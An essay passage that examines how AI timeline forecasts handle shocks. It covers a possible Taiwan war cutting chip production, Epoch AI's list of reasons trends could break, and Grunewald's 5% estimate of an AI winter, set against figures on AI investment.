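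The condition is less clear about war. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would reduce what is technically feasible, so "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves unclear whether the forecast assumes that the factories survive. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay responding to forecasts that reached into the 2030s, criticizes AI forecasters for rarely saying when they leave such shocks out. It argues that most of them assume a war over Taiwan would be largely about AI, and that China might attack for reasons unrelated to AI. The essay singles out the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts for not mentioning a possible conflict.

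The essay's figures suggest how much could be missing. At the time, the prediction market Manifold gave about a 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. One estimate the essay cites is that other chip makers would take 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's leading manufacturer. Another is that world production of microprocessors would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Multiplying each delay by 37% gives an expected delay of about seven months under the first estimate and five and a half years under the second. By comparison, Lifland's whole adjustment in December 2025 was a year and a half.

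These averages probably overstate the delay to AI itself, because developers would still have their existing chips and could keep improving their algorithms. The expected delay is also much smaller for a forecast of 2027 than for one of 2032. The essay accepts that ignoring an unrelated war was reasonable when forecasters expected the decisive advances by about 2027, as the AI Futures Project now does again.

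Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is clearer about what could break the trends. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a deviation. The list usefully identifies possible reasons to discount a forecast, but readers have to supply the probabilities themselves. The report also finds that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will.

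### An AI winter with a definition

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. Few forecasts of an interruption are specific enough to check in this way. Under this definition, disappointment and bad publicity don't count as a winter unless investment also falls by that much.

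Grunewald's estimate is low by historical standards. Two AI winters between 1956, when the field got its name, and 2023 would imply about a 19% chance of another starting in the next seven years. If Haigh is right that the first winter hardly happened, the chance is about 10%. Grunewald gave a lower estimate because AI systems were already producing impressive results and attracting many users, whereas the earlier winters had followed failures to deliver.

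Global corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, and the decline was well under way when Grunewald published the estimate in March 2023. A 50% fall from the 2021 peak would have met Grunewald's definition of an AI winter, even though AI research was booming at the time.

Investment then almost tripled by 2025. Companies were still spending heavily in autumn 2026, though investors had become nervous. Amazon's capital spending passed $77 billion in a single quarter, more than twice its cash flow, and the Nasdaq share index fell 2.9% (Linford, 2026, *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*). Half the 2025 total would still exceed investment in 2023, but companies have since taken on debts and commitments that assume further growth.

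Grunewald's 5% chance of an AI winter can't be used directly as the discount on a forecast of transformative AI, because not every winter would delay it past the forecast date. If half would, the discount is 2.5%. The technical forecast may already include some of that discount, because Grunewald thought the most likely causes of a winter were larger models no longer bringing improvement, a continuing inability to handle unfamiliar situations, and a shortage of good data.
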